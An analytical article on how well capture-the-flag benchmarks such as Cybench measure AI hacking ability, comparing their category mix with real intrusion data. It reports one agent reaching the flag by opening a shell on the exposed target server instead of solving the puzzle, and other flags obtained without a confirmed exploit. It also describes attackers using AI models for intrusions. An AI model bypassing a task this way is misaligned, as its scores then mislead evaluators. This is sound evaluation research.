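# The weight of cryptography and reversing puzzles in capture-the-flag benchmarks for AI hacking

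## Capture-the-flag challenges, their categories and the stages of an intrusion

Capture the flag (CTF) is a computer-security contest. Players look for a deliberate weakness in a file, a program or a server they are given, and exploit it to recover a hidden string of text called the flag. The DEF CON hacker conference has hosted a famous CTF since the 1990s. Universities, companies, governments and hobbyists now run hundreds of contests a year to teach security, to recruit staff and for fun.

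AI researchers use collections of old contest challenges as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models. Three widely used collections are Cybench, NYU CTF Bench and InterCode-CTF. A model's headline score is the percentage of challenges it solves, and this has become shorthand for how well it can hack. The shorthand also matters outside research. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI and the AI Safety Institute, a British government body, have both used CTF challenges to judge the risk a model poses.

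### The jeopardy format

Most contests follow the jeopardy format, named after the American quiz show. Organisers post a set of separate challenges, which teams can attempt in almost any order, and solving one rarely helps with another. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes these challenges as artificial problems built for the contest. Each consists of files to download, a remote server to attack, or both.

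The flag makes a challenge easy to run because a program can check it without a human judge. By convention, it begins with the contest's name, followed by text in curly braces, so players recognise it on sight. CTFd's *Cyber Security Competitions* explains that teams in a contest send the flag to a scoring engine and receive points, usually more for harder challenges. Some organisers fill the braces with random characters, which nobody can guess. Others use a pun on the solution, so a player who has recovered half of it can sometimes guess the rest.

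In attack-defence, a rival format, each team has to break into the other teams' servers while patching its own and keeping it running. Janse van Rensburg and Baker consider this closer to real security work and jeopardy more of a game, but attack-defence contests cost more to set up and are harder to scale. Jeopardy is easier to turn into a benchmark because its challenges stand alone and an answer can be checked by comparing two strings.

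### Testing an AI agent on a challenge

A language model only produces text. To test it on a challenge, researchers connect it to an agent, a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. In Cybench, the commands run on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. The model receives the task text, writes a short plan and one command, sees the output, and continues writing commands until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares this routine to that of a human player, who guesses what kind of flaw the puzzle contains, tries a tool, and revises the guess.

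One example is MOTP, a challenge that Zhang and colleagues took from a Hong Kong contest. The task text gives little more than the name of a server and a list of files, which contain the source code of a login page that asks for a password and several one-time codes. One file shows that the user name and password are both "admin". Another contains a subtler mistake. It compares the codes using the programming language PHP's loose equality, which converts values to a common type first, so the logical value "true" counts as equal to almost any text. An agent that sends "true" in place of each code passes the check and gets the flag. The agent's own copy of the files holds only a dummy flag, so it has to carry out the attack on the server as well as understand it. It scores 1 if the string it submits matches the real flag and 0 otherwise.

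The other two benchmarks work similarly. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) shows the model each challenge's description, list of files and any server address, but hides the flag. InterCode-CTF, introduced in *InterCode* (2023), combines an instruction, some files and a hidden flag in a Linux command line.

A yes-or-no score doesn't show how an agent got the flag. While building Cybench, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent had skipped a puzzle by opening a command line directly inside the target server, which the test set-up had left in the same environment as the agent. The team then separated the two. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts systematically in the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models on challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF. They could confirm an exploit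 behind only 62 to 87 per cent of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. AI judges did most of the classification, though security researchers who re-marked a sample mostly agreed with them.

Cheating does not explain the whole shortfall. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in the output of a command. Human reviewers concluded that the model had worked out the flag by reasoning in 115 of these cases and had remembered it from training data in nine. Even so, a solved challenge in any category is weaker evidence of skill than it appears.

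### The categories

Organisers sort their challenges into categories, and six names recur.

Cryptography challenges give the player an encrypted message, or a server that encrypts data, and the player must recover the original text or the secret key. The weakness is usually in how the cipher is used rather than in the cipher itself. *unix-ctf* (2026) mentions an easy InterCode-CTF task that amounts to undoing a Caesar shift, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. A harder task in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) supplies a public key and an encryption script, and the player must break RSA, a standard public-key cipher, three times.

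Reverse engineering, or reversing, means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The program consists of machine instructions, which players turn back into roughly readable code with tools such as Ghidra. Typically the program accepts one secret input and rejects all others, and the player must deduce it from the instructions.

In forensics challenges, the player investigates data that somebody has left behind, such as a disk image, a copy of a computer's memory or a recording of network traffic. The player has to identify the data's format and find or write a tool that can read it. One challenge in NYU CTF Bench is a file of seemingly random numbers that encode a QR code.

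In web challenges, the player attacks a flawed website. A common flaw is SQL injection, where the site passes a visitor's input straight to its database, so the visitor can run database commands by typing them. A typical task is to extract the database's contents through a search box or login form.

Binary exploitation is called "pwn", from "own", because the player takes control of somebody else's program. The target is a compiled program, usually running on a remote server, and the player uses a flaw such as a memory error to make it run commands of their choosing. In a buffer overflow, the textbook case, the program sets aside space for a fixed number of characters, the player sends more, and the excess overwrites the data that determine which instruction runs next. Players often have to reverse-engineer the program before attacking it, but a pure reversing challenge normally has no live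 server to take over.

The miscellaneous category holds challenges that don't fit the others. Janse van Rensburg and Baker give the example of reading a maze generator's code and then solving the maze. InterCode-CTF has a general skills category instead, because its challenges come from picoCTF, a beginner-friendly contest run by Carnegie Mellon University and aimed at school students. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) lists "general" as one of that contest's six categories. General skills tasks teach basic command-line use, and the simplest require little more than printing a file's contents.

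All of these labels come from contest organisers, not from studies of attacks. CTFd, which runs contests and sells software for them, publishes its list in *CTF Challenge Categories* and uses it to set the difficulty of its events. The list has a separate networking category for recorded traffic, which other organisers put under forensics. Janse van Rensburg and Baker found 26 distinct categories across the 22 contests they examined closely.

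The boundaries between categories are also loose. Organisers filed one challenge used in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) under cryptography, but the paper describes it as a reversing and encoding puzzle. It describes another, filed under miscellaneous, as reverse engineering and forensics. *InterCode* treats binary exploitation and forensics as kinds of cryptography.

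The labels still reflect real differences in skill. Teams often divide a contest's challenges by category, with each member taking the kind they are good at. Janse van Rensburg and Baker also observe that harder contests lean towards binary exploitation, web and reversing, which they regard as closer to real exploits, while beginners' contests include more miscellaneous puzzles. But the mix of categories in any contest depends on what the organisers wanted to write, what their players enjoy and how hard the event was meant to be. Researchers who build a benchmark from old contests start with that mix, and nothing in the process adjusts it to match the mix of skills that attackers use.

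### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into an organisation's systems, together with what the attacker does there. Security analysts describe intrusions with a vocabulary drawn from real attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue called ATT&CK, which it describes as "grounded in real-world observations" (MITRE, 2026). The catalogue lists techniques, which are the particular things attackers do, and groups them under tactics, which are the reasons for doing them. For example, copying passwords out of a computer's memory is a technique under the tactic of getting hold of passwords.

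The current version of ATT&CK, which dates from October 2026 according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has fifteen tactics in the part that covers ordinary company networks. The lists of fourteen still in circulation predate April 2026, when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The aims below paraphrase MITRE's definitions.

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
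| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the attack |
| Resource Development | Set up the resources the attack will need |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Stealth | Hide, or pass for normal activity |
| Defense Impairment | Break security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening |
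| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn how the network is laid out |
| Lateral Movement | Move from one machine to others |
| Collection | Gather data that serve the goal |
| Command and Control | Communicate with the compromised machines and steer them |
| Exfiltration | Take the data out |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

Attackers skip some of the tactics in the table and return to others several times, so the table's order is not a fixed sequence. A single action can also serve two tactics at once.

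A 2025 attack on Nevada's state government illustrates several stages on the list. The attackers used ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays for their release. According to an executive briefing by the State of Nevada, they got in through a file that a user had downloaded from a spoofed or manipulated online source months before the attack was detected. The user was led there by search-result poisoning, in which attackers get a fake page to rank highly so that people mistake it for the real one. In ATT&CK's terms, preparing the bait is Resource Development, the download is Initial Access, and running the malicious code is Execution.

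Attackers try to keep their foothold even if somebody restarts the computer (Persistence), and they need a channel for sending instructions to the machine (Command and Control). In Nevada, the attacker then tried to reach further into the network with compromised credentials and remote-access methods. This involves Credential Access and Lateral Movement, and it also helps with Stealth, since a login with a valid password looks much like a member of staff at work. An attacker at this point also has to find out which machines matter (Discovery) and usually wants administrator rights (Privilege Escalation).

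Before releasing the ransomware, the attacker tried to delete or degrade the backups that would have let state officials restore their systems without paying. On 24 August 2025 the state's technology office noticed that a number of virtual machines had gone down, and found the ransomware. Attacking the backups and releasing the ransomware both belong under Impact. Many ransomware gangs also copy files beforehand and threaten to publish them, which adds Collection and Exfiltration.

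This attacker had no task description, no folder of relevant files, and no flag to confirm that a step had worked. The intrusion took months, each step depended on earlier ones, and the network's owners could have noticed at any point. Zhang and colleagues grant that a CTF challenge typically exercises one skill in isolation, while a real attack may chain several flaws together, but they maintain that carefully chosen challenges can be good proxies for real hacking. A benchmark's value as a proxy then depends heavily on which challenges it includes, and a score that comes mostly from a few categories may be a poor measure of the ability to carry out an intrusion.

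## Counting the challenges in each category

Auditing a headline score starts with counting the challenges behind it. Zhang and colleagues list the category of every task in Cybench, and Shao and colleagues break down NYU CTF Bench by year and contest round. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues give the totals for InterCode-CTF in *Language Agents as Hackers*, a workshop paper on how they built it. Together, these sources give each benchmark's category mix, which is the share of its challenges in each category.

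| Category | Cybench (40) | NYU CTF Bench (200) | InterCode-CTF (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 16 (40%) | 52 (26%) | 19 (19%) |
| Reverse engineering | 6 (15%) | 51 (25.5%) | 27 (27%) |
| Forensics | 4 (10%) | 15 (7.5%) | 15 (15%) |
| Web | 8 (20%) | 19 (9.5%) | 2 (2%) |
| Binary exploitation | 2 (5%) | 39 (19.5%) | 4 (4%) |
| Miscellaneous (InterCode-CTF: general skills) | 4 (10%) | 24 (12%) | 33 (33%) |
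| *Cryptography, reversing and forensics together* | 26 (65%) | 118 (59%) | 61 (61%) |
| *Web and binary exploitation together* | 10 (25%) | 58 (29%) | 6 (6%) |

Cryptography, reversing and forensics make up about six in ten challenges in all three benchmarks, but the mix of categories differs considerably. Cybench is weighted heavily towards cryptography, NYU CTF Bench has almost equal numbers of cryptography and reversing challenges, and general skills is the largest category in InterCode-CTF. The shares of web and binary exploitation vary even more. Cybench has four times as many web tasks as binary exploitation tasks, NYU CTF Bench has twice as many binary exploitation challenges as web ones, and InterCode-CTF has hardly any of either.

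Each task also counts for more in a smaller benchmark. One task is worth 2.5 percentage points of the headline score in Cybench but 0.5 in NYU CTF Bench. Cybench has two binary exploitation tasks, so a model can score only 0, 50 or 100 per cent in that category on a single run.

### How the counting rule changes the shares

These figures use the organisers' labels unchanged, and some labels are debatable. The organisers labelled one Cybench task both web and miscellaneous, and Zhang and colleagues filed it under web because that label is more descriptive. If they had filed it under miscellaneous, the combined share of web and binary exploitation would be 22.5 per cent instead of 25.

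The label on a single challenge can be just as arguable. Back to the Past, a Cybench web task, hides its secret in an old version of some code that somebody tried to delete from Git, a system for tracking changes to files. Another organiser might well have called this forensics, which would raise the share of cryptography, reversing and forensics to 67.5 per cent. In NYU CTF Bench, the labels may instead overstate the share of these three categories. Shao and colleagues explain that some of their reversing challenges require the player to exploit a flaw in a program running on a server, which sounds a lot like binary exploitation. If ten of the 51 reversing challenges were reclassified this way, the three categories' share would fall from 59 to 54 per cent.

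The catch-all category makes a bigger difference. In NYU CTF Bench, "miscellaneous" includes taking apart Android apps and analysing network traffic, which other contests would file under reversing or forensics. In Cybench, two of the four miscellaneous tasks have "pickle" in their titles, after Python's format for storing objects. Such tasks usually involve getting forbidden code past a filter, which is closer to exploitation. An auditor can keep the catch-all category separate, leave it out, or assign it to one side. The table shows the combined share of cryptography, reversing and forensics under each choice.

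| Counting rule | Cybench | NYU CTF Bench | InterCode-CTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-all kept as a separate category | 65% | 59% | 61% |
| Catch-all left out of the count | 72% | 67% | 91% |
| Catch-all added to the three categories | 75% | 71% | 94% |

The rule matters a great deal for InterCode-CTF because general skills make up a third of the benchmark. The first row shows what the headline score consists of, since general skills tasks count towards that score. The second row is better for comparing the specialised skills with each other. The last row is an upper limit, which is unrealistic for InterCode-CTF because printing a file's contents barely counts as forensics.

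The count also depends on the version of the benchmark. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, publishes a port of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark that runs 39 of the 40 tasks. In March 2026 the port's maintainers removed MOTP, the web task with the one-time codes, over a concern about its software licence. This leaves seven web tasks and raises the combined share of cryptography, reversing and forensics to 67 per cent. The change is small, but scores from the port aren't quite comparable with scores from the full set. Versions of InterCode-CTF differ more. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used 85 of its 100 tasks, including only one of the four on binary exploitation.

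### First solve times by category

Counting challenges gives a two-minute exercise the same weight as a day-long problem. Zhang and colleagues measure difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took to solve a challenge in competition. In Cybench, it ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The table below sorts the 40 tasks by their published times.

| Category | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 3 hours | Over 3 hours | Median |
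|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 4 | 8 | 4 | 63 min |
| Reverse engineering | 2 | 3 | 1 | 33 min |
| Forensics | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 min |
| Web | 2 | 5 | 1 | 48 min |
| Binary exploitation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 59 min |
| Miscellaneous | 0 | 3 | 1 | 122 min |
| All tasks | 11 | 22 | 7 | 52 min |

Four of the seven Cybench tasks that took more than three hours are cryptography tasks, including the two slowest, Robust CBC (24 hours 54 minutes) and Diffecient (7 hours 34 minutes). The two binary exploitation tasks took 42 and 75 minutes, although one table in the paper lists the quicker one at 33 minutes. Cybench therefore has no very hard binary exploitation task, so a perfect score in that category would be weak evidence of a model's limits.

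Cryptography, reversing and forensics account for nine of the 11 quickest tasks, 12 of the 22 in the middle and five of the seven slowest, so their share is highest among the quickest and slowest tasks. Weak models' scores depend largely on the quick tasks, and differences between the strongest models depend on the slow ones, so these categories affect both more than their 65 per cent share of all tasks suggests.

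Adding up the times gives a similar result. The 40 first solve times total about 86 hours, of which cryptography accounts for 61 per cent and binary exploitation for 2 per cent. A single challenge, Robust CBC, accounts for 29 per cent of the total, so these shares depend heavily on it.

First solve times are also less precise than they look. HackTheBox, the security-training company behind 17 of the tasks, did not publish them, so Zhang and colleagues took the earliest time for each challenge among the eight teams that had solved every challenge in the company's contest. These times are measured from the start of the contest, so they may include time a team spent on other challenges. The 52 minutes for MOTP is a guess. It was first solved 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest, but new challenges had come out at the four-hour mark, and the organisers rated this one easy.

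HackTheBox also had far more teams (4,493) than SekaiCTF (981), which was run by a group of CTF enthusiasts. A larger field is more likely to include somebody who solves a given challenge quickly. Six of the seven slowest tasks come from SekaiCTF, including all four cryptography tasks, so the long times may partly reflect that contest's style and field of players.

NYU CTF Bench has no solve times, and its challenges carry between 1 and 500 points, which their writers assigned by judgement. Shao and colleagues describe the final-round challenges as significantly harder than the qualifying ones, so the round can serve as a crude measure of difficulty. Cryptography, reversing and forensics make up 56 per cent of the 125 qualifying challenges and 64 per cent of the 75 final ones. Binary exploitation falls from 23 to 13 per cent. The two rounds do not fit the pattern Janse van Rensburg and Baker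 observed, in which harder contests lean towards binary exploitation and web.

InterCode-CTF tasks vary much less in difficulty. Yang and colleagues took an average of 3.5 minutes to solve each task while assembling the benchmark, and up to 15 minutes for the difficult ones.

### How the benchmark builders chose their challenges

The three teams' stated selection criteria concern difficulty, age and whether a challenge still works. None of the teams set out to favour cryptography or reversing, and the category mix was a by-product of these criteria.

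For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues first looked for professional-level contests from 2022 to 2024 with public challenges. They rated each contest on how many of its challenges worked, how easy they were to run and how good the accompanying solutions were. From the chosen contests they picked tasks across the six usual categories, aiming for a smooth rise in first solve time. They also looked for tasks that represent real hacking well, including a few based on publicly catalogued flaws in real software. These criteria ensure that every category appears but don't fix any category's share of the tasks.

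The contests they drew on pull in different directions:

| Contest | Tasks | Cryptography | Reversing and forensics | Web and binary exploitation | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox 2024 | 17 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| SekaiCTF 2022 and 2023 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GlacierCTF 2023 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| HKCert | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the team had used only HackTheBox, cryptography would make up 24 per cent of the benchmark instead of 40. The combined share of cryptography, reversing and forensics would still be 65 per cent, because HackTheBox supplies most of the reversing and forensics tasks. All four tasks from SekaiCTF 2022 are cryptography. Their first solve times range from one hour to almost 25 hours, so the team may have chosen them partly to widen the range of difficulty.

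NYU CTF Bench takes its challenges from a single contest, which New York University holds during its annual Cybersecurity Awareness Week (CSAW). Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges and validated 200. They checked by hand that each could still be solved despite changes in software versions, that its files were complete and that any server accepted connections. Old challenges with a live server have more parts that can break, so this step may have removed a larger share of the web and binary exploitation challenges than of the cryptography ones, but it's hard to tell by how much.

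Cryptography, reversing and forensics together make up between 54 and 65 per cent of the validated challenges in every year from 2017 to 2023. This consistency suggests that the high share is typical of the contest and not the result of one unusual year. The number of web challenges varies far more, with none from 2018 or 2022 and six from 2023.

InterCode-CTF leaves out many web problems because its test environment has no web browser, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the authors built the set in six hours. They solved problems on picoCTF's website, copied the files into the benchmark and solved the problems again there to check that they worked.

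A comparison with picoCTF's own practice library suggests that much of the web and binary exploitation material was lost in copying to InterCode-CTF. *CTF for education* (Lyu, Dotson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 per cent of the library's more than 270 exercises are web and 13.5 per cent binary exploitation, against 2 and 4 per cent in InterCode-CTF. The paper's published shares add up to 110 per cent, so some must be wrong, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. Cryptography, reversing and forensics were already about half of picoCTF's material, at 57 per cent of the library as published or 52 per cent after scaling the total to 100. Copying mainly replaced web and binary exploitation with general skills, which rose from at most 22.5 per cent to 33.

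Lyu and colleagues also describe 24/7 CTF, a community-run, jeopardy-style practice site whose 72 challenges have a different mix. Excluding the tutorial, 14 per cent are cryptography, 14 per cent reversing, 21 per cent web and 20 per cent binary exploitation. Another 12.5 per cent are networking, which some organisers would file under forensics. Even with networking included, cryptography, reversing and forensics make up only about 40 per cent of the site. Web and binary exploitation together make up 41 per cent, well above their share in any of the three AI benchmarks.

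### Topics in 15,963 written solutions

The benchmarks cover a handful of contests. Švábenský, Čeleda and colleagues (2020) took a wider view in *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges*. They analysed 15,963 solutions from CTFtime, the main website for the CTF community, to find out which parts of a university security curriculum the contests teach. Players had published these solutions after events held from January 2012 to October 2020.

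The researchers measured each category's share by counting keywords in the challenges' solutions. They extracted 1,623 keywords by hand from an international curriculum guideline, which divides security into eight areas and 55 smaller units, and each keyword belongs to one unit. A program then searched every solution for the keywords, ignoring word endings, so that "encrypting" matches "encryption". Long solutions contain more keywords, so the program converted each solution's matches into proportions. If a solution has five matches, one for cryptography and four for network services, cryptography gets 0.2 and network services 0.8. A unit's overall share is the average of its proportions across all solutions.

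Cryptography ranked first among the 55 units, at 14.9 per cent. Component design, whose main topic in this context is reverse engineering, followed at 8.8 per cent. Secure programming had 7.1 per cent, penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) 7.0, digital forensics 6.5 and the unit that covers web attacks 5.8. Cryptography and component design were among the top ten units in every year of the study. Burns and colleagues, whom Švábenský and colleagues cite, had earlier analysed about 3,600 solutions using the contests' usual categories instead of a curriculum, and they also ranked cryptography first.

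Cryptography, reversing and forensics add up to about 30 per cent here, half their share in the benchmarks, but the two figures measure different things. A benchmark tally puts each challenge in one category, while the keyword method divides each solution among all the topics it mentions. A solution to a cryptography challenge that describes connecting to a server is therefore counted partly as networking. Because of this difference, the figures don't show that the benchmarks contain twice as much of these three categories as ordinary contests. The ranking is more informative than the shares, and it shows that cryptography is prominent across the contest scene as a whole.

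Only 8,688 of the solutions, or 54 per cent, contained any keyword. The published shares for the eight areas add up to 100 per cent, so they must describe only those 8,688. Many of the rest were very short. When the researchers checked 80 solutions by hand, they found no false matches. However, they skipped solutions on personal blogs. Popular challenges also attract more write-ups, so the shares partly reflect what players enjoy writing about.

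The comparison between contest formats is the most useful part for an audit. In attack-defence contests, where teams break into each other's servers, cryptography's share drops to 5.1 per cent, and the area containing reverse engineering falls from 8.9 per cent to 2.1. Network-related topics rise from about 20 to 33 per cent. The attack-defence figures are imprecise because they come from only 84 solutions, but Švábenský and colleagues convincingly attribute the difference to attack-defence's reliance on networking skills and jeopardy's frequent use of standalone cryptography challenges. Jeopardy suits benchmarks because its challenges are self-contained, so a lean towards cryptography is partly a side effect of the format.

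### The mix in newer collections

Newer collections don't all follow the older pattern. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) introduced CTFTiny, a subset of NYU CTF Bench for researchers who cannot afford to run all 200 challenges. Its builders estimated difficulty from the results of 12 earlier agent set-ups and kept challenges that were neither trivial nor prohibitively hard. They wanted to preserve the variety of the full set, but this filter will shrink any category that agents find uniformly easy or uniformly hopeless. Because the mix of such a subset depends partly on what AI agents could do when it was selected, the challenges in each category need to be counted again.

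CTF-Dojo, a collection for training and testing agents, draws on a wider range of contests. The appendix to *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) labels the challenges by contest and category, and lists 24 from the 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021 editions of 0CTF. Sixteen of these (two thirds) are binary exploitation, and six (a quarter) are cryptography or reversing, with three of each. The other two are miscellaneous. One contest can't represent the whole collection, but a benchmark built only from 0CTF would have almost the opposite skew to Cybench, even though both consist of jeopardy challenges with the same category names.

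## Describing the intrusions that the score is meant to represent

Category skew is the gap between a benchmark's category mix and the mix of skills attackers use in the intrusions the score is meant to represent. An auditor therefore has to describe those intrusions before judging whether Cybench has too much cryptography or the 0CTF contest too much binary exploitation.

Incident reports count how attackers got into organisations and what they did there. That makes the reports a reasonable starting point, although they don't list the skills behind each attack. Two of the main annual reports, published in 2026 by Verizon and Mandiant, mostly describe attacks from 2025.

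### Who is in the samples

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon, an American telecoms company, counts an incident as a breach only if data definitely reached someone unauthorised. Almost a hundred organisations contribute records, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) is based on a narrower source, the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out for clients during 2025. Mandiant says these took more than 500,000 hours in total. The percentages in the report's list of techniques rise in steps of about a quarter of a percentage point, which suggests roughly 400 cases.

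Ransomware appears in 48 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's sample but only 13 per cent of Mandiant's investigations. Part of the difference probably comes from how Verizon collects its data. It now gathers records in bulk from large public extortion campaigns, and it admits that ransomware may be overrepresented because examples are easy to find. Mandiant sees only organisations that hired a specialist firm, and it limits its statistics to targeted attacks.

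Neither report can include attacks that nobody noticed. Verizon's 48 per cent is a share of the attacks that succeeded, were detected and reached one of its contributors. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading the figure as an organisation's chance of suffering ransomware.

This filter favours attackers who are easy to notice. Extortionists must contact their victims to get paid, and in 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker. Spies try to stay hidden, and the median time from break-in to detection was 122 days for espionage, compared with nine days for ransomware. Espionage is therefore probably more common than either report suggests.

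Government records don't yet fill the gap. Official accounts of single attacks, such as Nevada's, give useful detail but no percentages. Australia has required larger organisations to report ransom payments since May 2025, but the duty applies only to those that pay, and 69 per cent of ransomware victims in Verizon's data did not pay.

### How attackers get in

The table shows the first step of each intrusion, where investigators could identify it. A dash means that the report gives no separate figure.

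| First way in | Verizon, breaches | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, ransomware | Mandiant, cloud systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Phishing messages | 16% | 6% | – | 15% |
| Deceiving somebody in a live conversation | 6% | 11% | – | 23% |
| Foothold left by another attacker | – | 10% | 30% | – |
| Guessing passwords by brute force | – | – | 20% | – |
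| Malicious or compromised website | – | 8% | 10% | – |
| Insider | – | 6% | – | 14% |
| Compromised supplier or other third party | – | 5% | – | 17% |

The two reports' categories don't match perfectly. Verizon's count excludes insider misuse and honest mistakes, and its phishing figure includes text messages, while Mandiant's covers only email. Even so, exploited flaws open about a third of intrusions in both reports, a surprisingly close match for samples that differ so much on ransomware. Entry methods differ for cloud targets, as the cloud column shows, with attackers mostly getting in by talking to people, tricking them or logging in.

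Stolen credentials matter more than the table suggests, because it records only the first step of each breach. They played a part at some point in 39 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's data. Their share as the first step fell from 22 per cent to 13 per cent in a year, partly because Verizon began counting live deception separately. Without that change, the figure would have been 16 per cent.

Attackers rarely exploit flaws they discovered themselves. Verizon studied an American government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Nearly half of those with recorded activity in the past year were attacked almost every day, and about 80 per cent of that group had been public since before 2024. An attacker can often reuse somebody else's exploit against an organisation that has not installed the fix.

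The three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in 2025, however, were zero-days, meaning that attackers were using them before the software's maker had a fix. All three were in internet-facing business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft.

Ransomware gangs often start their technical work inside a network, using access that someone else gained. Some groups specialise in breaking into as many organisations as possible and passing on the access, and Mandiant has seen the handover take less than 30 seconds. Others advertise access for sale. Verizon puts the typical price at around $700 for an ordinary user's account and around $1,300 for an administrator's.

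### What they do once inside

Mandiant sorts its findings by ATT&CK technique. These were the ten most frequent techniques in 2025, described in plain words. A case usually involves many techniques, so the shares add up to far more than 100 per cent.

| Technique | Share of investigations |
|---|---|
| Running commands or scripts | 45.9% |
| Gathering data in one place, ready to remove | 39.6% |
| Looking through files and folders | 33.5% |
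| Reaching other machines through remote-access services | 30.6% |
| Exploiting an internet-facing application | 27.7% |
| Disguising files or code | 27.2% |
| Removing traces | 24.8% |
| Bringing in tools from outside | 24.5% |
| Finding out who uses a machine | 24.0% |
| Using a company's remote-access systems to get in or stay in | 23.8% |

Only one of these techniques, exploiting an application, necessarily involves breaking software. Much of the rest is routine work for a system administrator: running commands, looking for files and logging in to other machines. Attackers often do it with administrators' own tools. In the ransomware cases, Mandiant found legitimate and commercial tools much more often than malware. Verizon reports that the use of remote-management software in complex intrusions rose by 240 per cent in a year, from a low starting point, while traditional backdoors became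 less common.

Intruders who want higher permissions usually look for passwords before they look for software flaws. Mandiant saw attackers extract stored credentials from an operating system in 13.6 per cent of cases, find carelessly stored ones in 10.4 per cent, and exploit a software flaw to gain higher permissions in 1 per cent. Verizon reports a higher figure for such exploits, 9 per cent of a more detailed subset of incidents, although another sentence in its report implies 17 per cent.

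The last stage depends on what the attacker wants. Ransomware gangs increasingly target backups, as Nevada's attacker did, along with login systems and the software that runs virtual machines. Spies have no reason to break anything and may spend months reading.

All these figures count cases, so they are limited evidence about skill. Running a command ranks near the top because almost everything else requires it, not because it's difficult. A rare step can still decide whether an attack succeeds, particularly against a well-defended target. Frequencies are therefore a better guide to what an attacker must be able to do routinely than to where a weaker attacker would get stuck.

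### What attackers have used AI for

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Verizon data on 793 malicious actors it had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. The actors' requests included malware development and help with live attacks. Anthropic matched each actor's activity to ATT&CK techniques. The median actor sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50, over many sessions that covered an attack from beginning to end.

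The work differs by stage. In preparation, attackers used models to research targets and build tools. Verizon's review of the year mentions VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days. Of the techniques Anthropic recorded for gaining access, 44 per cent concerned phishing and 32 per cent concerned exploiting flaws. The help with phishing doesn't seem to have let attackers into many more systems, since phishing's share of initial access stayed at 16 per cent.

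AI has also done some of the searching inside a victim's systems. Mandiant investigated a case where attackers tampered with a shared software package to make it install a credential-stealing program. The program checked whether the victim's computer had AI assistants installed and, if so, had them look for configuration files, so the attackers didn't need to supply their own AI model. It then tried to collect access tokens for two services that programmers use to share code.

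Most of the activity in Anthropic's data used familiar techniques. For each technique, Verizon counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that perform it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. The measure would miss a completely new technique, because it relies on a catalogue of known ones. The data also cover only people whom Anthropic caught, and Anthropic placed fewer than 1 per cent of them in its high or critical risk groups.

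A few cases were more advanced. In November 2025 Anthropic described a state-sponsored espionage campaign that AI had largely carried out, which Verizon calls the first documented case of its kind. According to Verizon, the more novel cases stood out more for joining several stages together, or leaving decisions about targets to the AI agent, than for their individual techniques. No CTF category covers joining stages or choosing targets.

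Mandiant saw attackers use AI for reconnaissance, deception and writing malware in 2025, but did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. That fits the Anthropic data reasonably well. AI made existing attacks faster and easier for many people, but very few had it run most of an attack.

### Three attacker profiles

An average attacker would be a poor standard for comparison, because extortion gangs, intelligence agencies and people looking for unknown flaws spend their time on different work. A benchmark may represent one group's work accurately but not another's.

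The table divides 100 points among seven kinds of work for each attacker. The first five resemble CTF categories closely enough to compare, and the sixth overlaps with general skills. The weights are illustrative. They start from the incident reports where those give a usable number and rely on judgement elsewhere. All are rounded to the nearest five, so a zero means "very little" rather than "never".

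| Kind of work | Mass extortion | State espionage | Research into unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking ciphers or exploiting their misuse | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Working out what compiled software does | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Making sense of recovered files, backups and traffic | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Attacking web applications | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Exploiting compiled programs, including those on network devices | 5 | 15 | 30 |
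| Using the command line and ordinary administrators' tools | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Deceiving people, or buying, stealing and guessing credentials | 20 | 10 | 0 |

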